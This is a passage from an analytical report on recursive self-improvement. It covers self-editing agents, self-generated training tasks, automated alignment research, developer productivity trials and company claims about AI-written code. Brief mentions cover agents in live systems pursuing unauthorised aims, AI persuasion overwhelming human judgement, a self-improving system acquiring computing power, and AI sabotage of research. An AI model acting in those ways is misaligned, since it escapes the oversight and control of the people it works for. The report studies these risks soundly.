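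When the researchers trained the model on the passages alone, it answered 33.5 per cent of the questions correctly. After two rounds of learning to write notes, it answered 47 per cent, slightly more than when it trained on notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. The process is recursive in a limited sense, since the model learns from notes it wrote itself, but people chose the passages, the questions and the training procedure. The model also gradually forgot earlier passages as it studied new ones.

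Programs can be checked more reliably than answers to questions about a text. Later in 2025, Yuxiang Wei and colleagues trained the weights of a coding agent on bugs that the agent had planted in software, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose by about ten percentage points. People had again written the training algorithm, and it stayed fixed, so neither experiment was the clearest case of recursive self-improvement.

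### Has any of these systems accelerated itself?

None of these experiments shows a system speeding up its own progress. To do that, a system would have to find each improvement more easily than the last one of similar size, using the same computing power, over several rounds. Zhang and colleagues say that hyperagents do "not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement" and report that progress levels off within a few hundred rounds. This fits the prediction in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that changes to a scaffold would bring quick gains that soon run out.

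The transfer test comes closest to showing that self-improvement accelerates. It shows that an edited meta agent can be far better than the original at improving a new task agent. But it compares the meta agent at only two points, so the result would look the same whether the agent learned faster and faster or learned nearly everything in its first twenty rounds.

The levelling off is only weak evidence against acceleration in other systems. The fixed tasks may have run out of easy improvements, and the fixed language model limited what any scaffold could achieve. Hyperagents edited themselves with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a model from 2025, and STOP's results with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 show that self-improvement can depend heavily on the model. A system that could also retrain its model might keep improving for longer, but each round would be slower and more expensive.

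A direct test would compare meta agents from several stages of the same run, say after 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 rounds. Each would get the same new task, the same starting agent that already knew the output format, and the same computing power. Gains of 5, 6, 8, 11 and 15 points would mean that the system was getting better at improvement by increasing amounts, while gains of 5, 12, 14, 15 and 15 would mean that it had learned a few useful techniques and then stopped. The main runs on paper review and robotics each used about 84 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so a university laboratory could probably afford the test.

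## Systems that choose their own tasks

The hyperagents could rewrite nearly all of their own code, but people chose the agents' tasks. Step 6 of the argument requires a machine to decide for itself what to do next, which can mean at least four things. Suppose an agent maintains the junk mail filter.

| Choice | What the agent might decide | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Practice problem | To train on more messages that spell words with digits | Test the filter on held-out mail afterwards |
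| Next step towards a given goal | To look for a fault in yesterday's data before suspecting the code | See whether the fault was there |
| Research question | To study whether senders' habits reveal more than their words | Wait, perhaps for years, to see if the answer is useful |
| Final goal | To protect people's attention, and so to hide newsletters they asked for | No agreed method |

Evidence that a system makes one of these choices well says little about the others.

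### Inventing practice problems

A learner that invents its own practice problems could waste time on trivial or unsolvable ones. *POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) describes a system that excludes both. The system searches for a new task and a change to its own problem solver at the same time. It accepts the pair only if it can show that the old solver fails at the task and that the changed solver succeeds and can still do everything it learned before.

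Suppose the solver can add and subtract single digits. PowerPlay rejects the task "add 3 and 5" because the solver can already do it. It also rejects a change that lets the solver add three-digit numbers but spoils its subtraction. If another change adds the new skill and leaves the old ones intact, PowerPlay adopts it and looks for the next task. Doing an old task much faster also counts as a new task.

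PowerPlay accepts the first pair of new task and solver change that it can verify, which limits the computation needed for the search but favours easy tasks. Schmidhuber admits that a long series of easy tasks could delay harder and more valuable ones. He expects the easy ones to run out soon, because each new skill also solves many tasks that the system has never tried. His conditions don't require a task to be useful, so learning to answer "7" to the pattern 0110 would qualify. He leaves open when such self-made tasks help with tasks set from outside the system.

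Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tested a system that makes its own tasks for simulated two-legged walkers. POET keeps altering obstacle courses, for example by widening a gap or raising a stump, and trains a separate neural network to walk each course. It can keep a course that no current walker can finish if one seems likely to finish it after some training. It also tries walkers on each other's courses and replaces a course's walker when another does better.

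POET's walkers finished courses that networks could not learn by training on those courses alone, or by working through a direct series of increasingly hard ones. Exchanging walkers between courses was essential, because a skill learned on one course was sometimes needed on another. An indirect series of lessons chosen by a machine can therefore succeed where a direct one fails. But people had defined the kinds of obstacle and the score for walking, so POET could not invent a new kind of obstacle, such as a ladder. According to *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, the original demonstration also had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation.

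A language model can invent a much wider range of tasks because it can write programs. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model proposes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. Suppose the program doubles every number in a list and adds up the results, so that 1, 2, 3 gives 12. The model can then practise predicting the 12, finding an input that gives 12, or working out the program from several inputs and outputs. A computer can check each answer, even though no person wrote the problem. The "zero" in the title means that people supplied no practice problems, but the model had already trained on ordinary text.

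### Neither too easy nor impossible

The part of the system that proposes problems also needs a reward for getting the difficulty right. Training by trial and error makes the solver more likely to repeat its better attempts, so it learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail or all succeed. A simple rule is to give such problems a score of zero and to score any other problem by the share of attempts that fail. Another is to multiply the share that succeed by the share that fail, which favours problems that the solver gets right half the time.

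| Successes in ten attempts | Share that fail, or zero if all attempts end alike | Share that succeed × share that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Neither rule measures whether practice will help. A problem that asks for a randomly chosen digit may well score 0.9 under the simple rule, because the solver will guess right about once in ten attempts, but nobody can get better at it. Absolute Zero excludes some problems of this kind by rejecting programs whose output changes between runs. A more direct check would be to retest the solver after practice and reward the problems on which it improved.

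### Planting bugs and fixing them

Yuxiang Wei and colleagues applied this method to real software in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025). Their coding agent trained on bugs it had planted itself. A single model damages a working program when given one prompt and repairs it when given another. Every task can be solved, because the original program is a solution.

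A failed repair becomes a new bug to fix. The bad patch to the salary program, for example, could have become one if the tests had caught it. Because the patch looks like a sensible fix, it would have been good practice at finding subtle faults.

When simply asked to plant bugs, the model made superficial changes to single lines. Other methods made a small but meaningful difference to how much it learned. Training on a constant supply of new bugs also worked better than training only on repairs to bugs from earlier rounds. This suggests that the model benefited from practice that kept up with its ability.

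Some planted bugs may still be too hard to learn from. *SWE-growth* (2026) describes a system in which one model plants bugs and another learns to fix them. A third model, which never changes, attempts the same repairs with the same budget. If it succeeds where the learner fails, the bug is probably hard but fixable. People chose the system's aim, which is to make the learner better at real bugs it hasn't practised on.

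### Choosing the next step

An agent with a fixed goal still has to decide what to try next. In June 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of how well its models and its researchers make such decisions. It used sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude investigated an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour before the session got back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and had them suggest a next step. Another Claude, which was also shown how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

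The judge preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) in 51 per cent of cases and the suggestion from Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) in 64 per cent.

This doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments where the researcher could have done better. On a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong move, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If that rate is right for Mythos Preview, its suggestions would usually be better only if researchers went wrong in more than two-thirds of their decisions. This estimate is rough because neither set includes moments when the researcher's choice was neither very good nor very bad.

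Selecting moments by how they turned out also confuses judgement with luck. If nine crashes in ten come from bad data, a researcher should check the data first. When the hardware turns out to be at fault, that sensible choice looks like wasted effort, and a model that suggested checking the hardware first would get credit for a poor guess.

An AI judge may also favour suggestions that resemble its own. Anthropic used the 127 strong moments to check for this, and the low score there shows that the judge didn't simply prefer whatever Claude wrote, though it could still have a smaller bias. The judge also had information about where the researcher's choice had led but had to infer where the model's would have led.

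The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same 129 moments. With so few moments, chance could shift each figure by eight or nine points. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### Research with a score to aim at

In the main experiments on automated research, people chose the research question, which is a bigger decision than choosing a next step. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 the AI safety problem of how to train a strong model using only the answers of a weaker one. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise machines more intelligent than themselves.

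A method's score was the share of the performance gap it recovered. Suppose the weak model gets 60 per cent of test questions right, and the strong model would get 80 per cent if it trained on correct answers. If the strong model trains on the weak model's answers instead and gets 75 per cent, the method has recovered three-quarters of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four methods that Anthropic calls among the most promising from earlier research, and recovered 23 per cent. Nine agents then worked in parallel for five days, for a total of 800 hours, and recovered 97 per cent. Their work cost about $18,000.

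The agents chose their own hypotheses and experiments, but people chose the problem and the scoring method and supplied working code for the earlier methods. People also suggested a different broad direction to each agent. Agents without these suggestions improved more slowly, finished with a lower score and soon converged on a few approaches. But more detailed guidance seemed to do harm. In preliminary tests, agents did worse when people prescribed the order of their work, because a fixed order kept them from checking a doubtful assumption with a small test before running a full experiment.

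The 97 per cent figure comes from one dataset and two small models. The agents could submit answers without limit, so they could have selected methods that scored well partly by luck on the test questions. Their best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, but another worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

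Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave similar agents ten problems, such as stopping a model from saying things it knows to be false, or from agreeing with whatever the user believes. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, devised training methods for small models, and each method took about half an hour of training to test. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the problem. The leading methods also improved the models on a held-out benchmark for every problem.

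For seven of the ten problems, the researchers also collected proposals from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents could keep the best of about 150 attempts. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, while six human proposals closed an average of 20 per cent. It also reports that the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best of those proposals.

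Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas make good starting points. Thirty runs that started from a human proposal did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose the direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help, although this had helped in the weak-to-strong project. The difference may be due to the newer model, or to the survey of published research that all the agents read first, which already gave them plenty of human ideas. They relied heavily on the survey, and 98 per cent of their methods for reducing flattery used one published technique.

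In another experiment, closer to recursive self-improvement, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of its safety training. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet had closed 65 per cent of the gap on an automated test of behaviour, while the version Anthropic released closed 72 per cent. A model can therefore do part of the work of training a stronger successor. But people decided which behaviours counted as failures, and Sonnet optimised its data for the same test used to measure its success.

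### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without a score. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was how to describe and control the personas that a language model can adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data is receiving data unlike what it was prepared for.

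Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), and gave them a 2 and a 1.

The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and debugging rented computers. The graders also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents did worse once those hypotheses ran into difficulty. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours based on small tests. With more than 100 hours left, it gave up looking for a detector and argued that none could exist. It had in effect chosen a new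 research question, and the grader called its reasoning "a huge leap".

Both agents asked AI reviewers for comments, who raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments. They finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, and saw nearly all the same failures, although Sol spent its whole budget in just over two days.

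Two papers are a small sample. The graders were co-authors of the study and knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Still, the graders' objections were specific, and the agents' own reviewers had raised many of them.

The study also had no human control group. A good researcher working alone for six days might also write a paper that NeurIPS would reject, since the original authors spent months on theirs. Kirgis and colleagues reply that more time would only have produced a longer paper with the same faults, because the graders objected to the choice of experiments, not their number. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, whose abilities in AI research Anthropic had deliberately limited.

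### Is research taste one more learnable skill?

Believers in self-improvement can accept these results and still argue that machines will learn research taste as they have learned other skills. Anthropic points out that language models once couldn't explain why a joke was funny and later became good at it. It considers the rise from 51 to 64 per cent an early sign that their research judgement is improving in the same way. It also argues that taste matters less than people suppose, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

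Wen and colleagues question whether research needs taste, or only a variety of ideas, if taste is judged solely by results. Whether variety can replace taste depends on how much each trial costs. Suppose one idea in fifty works for an agent without taste, and one in five for a good researcher. If a trial costs $10, a success costs the agent about $500 and the researcher $50, and few companies would care about the difference. If a trial costs $1 million, those costs rise to $50 million and $5 million.

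The agents in the August 2026 experiments could test ideas with very little compute. If small experiments are a poor guide to large ones, as Whitfill and Wu assume in their more pessimistic estimate, testing ideas for the largest models takes far more. Taste in choosing which ideas to test would then be most valuable in work on the largest models, where machines have had the least chance to acquire it.

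The comparison with jokes also leaves out how slowly feedback on research arrives. Anyone who understands a joke can tell in seconds whether an explanation of it is right, but it can take years to find out whether a research programme was worth choosing.

Machines might learn taste sooner than that. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict whether an experiment will work before anyone runs it. Wen and colleagues point out that automated researchers record their failures, which scientists rarely publish, so the logs of these systems could supply the training data. Researchers could test the predictions on experiments whose results nobody knows yet. But learning to predict which ideas will work wouldn't by itself enable a model to choose questions worth answering.

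AI reviewers are another possible source of feedback. If they can reliably distinguish good papers from bad ones, they could act as the verifier that open-ended research lacks. The study by Kirgis and colleagues can't show whether they have this ability, because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as accurate.

The reply is fairly convincing for problems with a quick and trustworthy score, where the agents of August 2026 gained nothing from starting with a researcher's idea. For open-ended questions, the models that Kirgis and colleagues tested clearly lacked the skill, but the researchers disagree about whether the models lacked creativity, lacked judgement, or couldn't abandon an approach once they had chosen it. Training on long projects might correct a habit of giving up too early or holding on too long. Teaching a machine which questions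 matter would be harder, because people often disagree about that until long afterwards.

No experiment here let the agents choose the initial research question. To test how well they choose, a laboratory could collect proposals from agents and from its own staff, pick some of each at random, and give each the same budget. Judges who didn't know where a proposal came from could compare the results a year or two later.

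### Who sets the final goal?

No system in these experiments set its own final goal and was judged right to do so. PowerPlay can invent an endless series of tasks without outside assignment, but Schmidhuber gave it its overall aim of continually adding skills without losing any. People also supplied the score for POET's walkers and the list of ten failures for Claude to correct. Agents in live systems have sometimes pursued aims that nobody authorised, which shows that a machine can depart from its assigned goal but not that it can choose a good one.

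Such a choice is hard to test even in principle. If people train a system to meet their own standard for goals, they have in effect given it its goal. They could instead let a system propose a goal and then decide whether they agree, but the persuasion experiments suggest that they might agree because the system had overwhelmed them with arguments, not because the goal was good.

Schmidhuber ended his paper by warning that it might be unwise to release a general version of PowerPlay on the internet, where it might control physical devices and acquire more computing power. It could cause trouble there even without a hostile aim. A system built only to keep learning would have a use for every computer it could get, because more computing power would let it solve more tasks.

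## Records and trials from working software and AI teams

AI could speed up the people who build it even if they still choose all its goals. To measure this, researchers can allow AI on a random selection of a programmer's tasks, forbid it on the rest, and compare how long the two groups of tasks take. If programmers chose when to use AI, they might use it mostly on easier tasks, which would make it look more useful than it is.

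### Trials in which chance decides

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial at METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

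In the study, a task that would take the developers 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it. They had expected AI to cut the time to 76 minutes, and afterward they believed it had cut it to 80. The margin of error runs from 102 to 139 minutes, so the slowdown may have been slight, but the developers' estimate of 80 was clearly wrong.

That slowdown is out of date, because the models date from early 2025. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that still citing the result three months later would be a mistake. The participant also admitted holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and large, open-ended ones that were hard to describe in advance.

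The same habit spoiled METR's next trial. From August 2025, METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten who had taken part before needed 18 per cent less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers needed 4 per cent less. Both results are consistent with AI making no difference. For the returning developers, the margin of error runs from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more.

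Many developers had refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers too. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent said they were keeping some tasks out of the trial, and one developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't tell how long a task had taken them.

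One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Suppose someone has two such tasks and eight ordinary ones, and each ordinary task takes ten hours without AI and nine and a half with it. If she submits only the ordinary tasks, the trial would show a 5 per cent saving. Across all ten tasks, AI would have cut her work from 120 hours to 80, a saving of a third.

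METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, and calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much AI has come to help. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports this view. It finds a 6 per cent speedup overall and a 12 per cent speedup on tasks where developers had predicted large savings before random assignment, which are the tasks they were most likely to withhold from the experiment. Even the 12 per cent speedup is far smaller than a reduction from 20 hours to two.

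METR could pay more for shorter trials, or give all developers the same fixed tasks. It could also decide by developer, instead of by task, who works with AI and who works without it. Developers could then no longer hold back a favourite task, but even more of those who dislike working without AI would refuse to join. All these designs get more expensive as AI improves, because the tasks without AI take longer by comparison. Maintaining open-source software is only part of what an AI laboratory does, so even a perfect trial of this kind would leave the effect on AI research uncertain.

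### More code, but not much more software

Records of ordinary work cover many more people. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports on a study by researchers at MIT and the Wharton School of over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. When developers used agents that edit code alongside them, lines written rose by 741 per cent, pull requests (proposed changes that others can review before they are added to the project) by 65 per cent and releases of finished software by 20 per cent.

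Developers wrote 8.4 times as much code but released 1.2 times as much software. The researchers blame "human bottlenecks" in the later stages, such as testing and review. In September 2026, MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reported a similar gap in work by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads.

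These developers chose whether to use AI. Those with a lot of code to write may have adopted agents first, which would exaggerate the rise in lines of code. Releases are also a crude measure, since one may contain a single correction and another a year's work. But the contents of a typical release would have to change a great deal for a 20 per cent rise in releases to represent anything close to the rise in code.

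### What AI companies count

The figures that AI companies publish about themselves bear most directly on whether AI speeds up AI research, but they are also the hardest to interpret, because each company decides what to count. Most of the Anthropic figures below come from the company's *When AI builds itself*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes both Google's share of AI-written code and the Epoch AI scale that defines "leads". OpenAI's share comes from a statement by its president, Greg Brockman, which appears in *RSI Is the New AGI*.

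| Claim | What the company counted | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's code (May 2026) | Lines merged into the company's codebase that it can trace to Claude | A line can be trivial or crucial |
| Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much code (second quarter of 2026) | Lines merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | Anthropic itself says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity |
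| Anthropic's researchers produce four times as much (March 2026) | The median guess of 130 staff, comparing Claude Mythos Preview with no AI at all | Anthropic expects the truth to be "somewhat lower" |
| Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research and development (August 2026) | Work that Claude mostly completes from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | Anthropic used its own models to rate the work |
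| OpenAI's models write about 80% of its code (April 2026) | Code that the models wrote or helped to write | Helping to write can mean very little |
| AI writes at least 75% of Google's new code (2026) | New code | A share of code isn't a share of the effort |

These shares have grown fast. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code was in the low single digits before February 2025, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) was still citing 50 per cent for Google in March 2026. But a share of code is weak evidence of who did the thinking, because Claude gets the same credit whether an engineer dictated every design decision or typed a single sentence and left the rest to Claude.

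Anthropic says that each engineer merges eight times as many lines of code as before, and that Claude writes 80 per cent of them. Together, these figures imply that the remaining lines have also increased, to about 1.6 times the old total. That would be strange in a company where some engineers say they haven't written any code for months. Anthropic explains that it can't trace all of Claude's code, and that the untraced lines include some that other software generated automatically. Claude's true share is therefore probably higher, and Anthropic's leaders have put it at 90 per cent or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

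The claim that Claude leads research also uses "lead" loosely. A person still has to supervise and correct the work, although Bodkin and colleagues point out that approving it doesn't require understanding it. The share of work that Claude led was under 1 per cent in February 2026, according to Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development, and rose to 26 per cent in six months. A loose definition can't easily explain that rise if the definition stayed the same, but the raters were also Claude models, and outsiders can't check their ratings.

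OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. A system that needs help that often can still save a lot of time, but its success rate includes some of the supervisor's work and so doesn't show what it could do alone.

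Anthropic instead has a Claude model judge whether each working session with Claude clearly achieved what the user wanted without corrections. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The rise probably reflects better models, but users may also have learned which problems to give Claude, or stopped checking the work closely enough to correct it.

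All three companies also sell the tools whose usefulness they report. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, who saw some marketing in Anthropic's essay but also "a lot of very sincere beliefs". Anthropic's warnings about its own figures make deliberate exaggeration less likely, but they don't show what the right figure is.

### Why people overestimate their own gains

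One problem with surveys is that people think about speed, while companies care about the value of the work. Suppose a researcher using AI does in a 40-hour week what would take her 120 hours without it. She is three times as fast. But if half of those 120 hours would have gone into an interactive chart that hardly matters to her project, and that she would never have made by hand, AI has made her week only about one and a half times as valuable.

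Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answers were that AI had made them three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question's wording. They estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 a year earlier and expected it to do so by 2.5 a year later.

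Even these lower figures may be too high. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged themselves in 2025, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two of them had published work METR could examine, and it was confident both had overstated the gain.

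Anthropic's survey avoids some of the confusion between speed and value because it asked staff only about the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. Their fourfold answer therefore isn't just a measure of speed, and can't simply be halved. But people can still misjudge how long those projects would have taken without AI. METR knows of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that compared developers' estimates with measured times on the same tasks, and the estimates were off by about 40 percentage points.

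METR recommends that AI companies ask about value, and that they ask managers, who may be less biased about other people's work than people are about their own. It also suggests asking workers how much money they would want in return for giving up AI for a month, then taking it away from some of them at random. Workers would have a reason to answer carefully because they might have to accept the deal.

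### How eight times the code becomes a much smaller gain

A bottleneck in review could explain why the amount of code rose eightfold while other gains were more modest. Suppose a team works 40 hours a week and makes ten software changes, each 100 lines long. Each change takes two hours to write, one to review, and one to plan and test. If an AI writes the code instantly, each change takes two hours and the team makes 20 a week. If the AI's changes are also four times as long, the team merges 8,000 lines a week instead of 1,000.

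It has eight times the code and twice as many changes, twenty instead of ten. If the original ten were the most important and each extra one is worth half as much, the value of its output has risen by only half.

Even this assumes that people can review 400 lines as quickly as 100. If they take as much care over each line as before, reviewing a change takes four hours and the whole change takes five. The team then makes eight changes a week, fewer than without AI. It can save time by asking for shorter code, reading less carefully or having another AI do some of the reading.

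Bodkin and colleagues found signs in public records that reviewers were reading code less carefully. They compared pull requests from early 2024 with those from late 2025 to mid-2026 in more than 2,000 code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. The amount of code from the median regular contributor rose by 183 per cent. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 per cent of their early level on changes with traces of AI use, and to 46 per cent on the others.

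If a contributor submits 2.8 times as much code as before and each line gets 36 to 46 per cent as many comments, reviewers make roughly 1 to 1.3 times as many comments per contributor. People seem to be giving their colleagues about as much attention as before, but that attention is spread over nearly three times as much code.

Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, though. Reviewers may comment less because the code is better, or because an automated reviewer has already made the same points. The share of ordinary pull requests that got any human review stayed at about 80 per cent. The share was below 30 per cent for accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, but such accounts got less review than others even before agents were common.

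Anthropic says that human review has become a new bottleneck, an example of Amdahl's law. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it is merged into the company's code. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that human engineers had missed and that later caused incidents on claude.ai.

People who rely on AI to read code as well as write it may also become worse at reviewing it. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), cited by Bodkin and colleagues, developers who used AI while learning a new programming library ended up worse at understanding, reading and debugging code than those who didn't, and they didn't save a significant amount of time on average. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that he barely looks at raw code any more.

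### Is AI itself improving faster?

One engineer's output is hard to measure, but if AI speeds up research across Anthropic, the company's models should improve by more each year than they used to. From August to October 2026, METR investigated this inside the company, where it interviewed staff and had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises the report that METR published on 5 November.

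Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, measured on the index of benchmarks that Anthropic uses (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 once other sources of uncertainty are included. It is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with much less confidence. On that estimate, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times its old one.

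The company's staff believe the gain is much larger. In informal polls in October, they estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Staff also told METR that AI mostly assists their research and rarely completes a piece of it alone.

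This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up the work that produces AI. It compares results instead of opinions, and outside investigators checked it. But it has no control group, so METR had to judge what would have happened without AI. The index consists of easily verified tasks, where gains may have been larger than elsewhere. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20 per cent higher, the acceleration would be 1.6-fold instead of 1.9-fold. On the other hand, METR may have underestimated future acceleration if automating more of the research speeds it up further.

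A faster pace isn't necessarily a self-sustaining one either, because METR ruled out only faster growth in computing power, not growth itself.

Assessments have differed even within the same autumn. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5-fold, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 estimated 1.7-fold. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic seemed already to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

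If the unreleased models are excluded, thezvi concedes, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, published in September before METR's report, Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Sceptics who had only public data were therefore not unreasonable. METR's findings are evidence against their view in Anthropic's case, but no outside body has published a comparable investigation of OpenAI or Google.

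The public can't check METR's conclusion either. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and according to Infobae, it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic's reason was that the details might help other companies speed up their own AI, which may well be true. METR also admits that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret some of the data.

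### Measurements that companies could publish

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measurements of how far AI has automated AI research and whether people can still oversee it. The table lists some that they would like companies to track, roughly from least to most effort.

| Measurement | What a change could mean | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers, and computing power's share of research spending | AI is replacing human labour | Companies regard spending as a commercial secret |
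| Actions that AI may take without human approval | AI is working more independently | Somebody has to collect the permissions from every team and keep the list up to date |
| How researchers spend their time, recorded by software | People have moved from writing code to checking it | Privacy |
| AI's attempts to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | The work needs closer oversight | Companies first have to define such attempts and build ways to detect them |
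| Faults in AI's work, grouped by how closely people had reviewed it | Review is failing to keep up | Each fault has to be found and traced to its source |

No single measurement would be enough. A company might have fewer researchers because it is short of money. But Chan and colleagues would be worried if AI took part in more of the important decisions while faults in its work became more common. They suggest that companies report the most sensitive figures to governments in confidence, and that governments publish only industry totals.

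Bodkin and colleagues object that nobody has decided what values of such measurements should lead a company to stop. They propose "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody can explain an important part, the company has to hold back every release that depends on it until somebody can. This would measure understanding directly, but it would slow down the work that AI had sped up.

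Cunningham and colleagues want figures that would show whether progress is close to sustaining its own acceleration. The most important are how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the laboratories, how research spending is divided among people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. An easier alternative to some of these figures would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would provide evidence on whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, a question Whitfill and Wu's data left open.

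They would also like a randomised trial of how much a more capable model adds to research. A laboratory could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one. Nobody would have to work without AI, so the trial would avoid the refusals that spoiled METR's.

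## Case reports of large rewrites, gamed tests and unauthorised actions

AI companies have not published most of those figures, so outsiders still learn a good deal from case reports, which describe a single event in detail. One reliable report proves that something can happen, but not how often, because somebody chose that event to write about. If fifty companies ask an AI to rewrite a large program and only the one that succeeds publishes an account, readers will see one attempt and one success. Accident reports make failures look more common than they are, because nobody writes about the times when agents followed their instructions.

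### Half a million lines in eleven days

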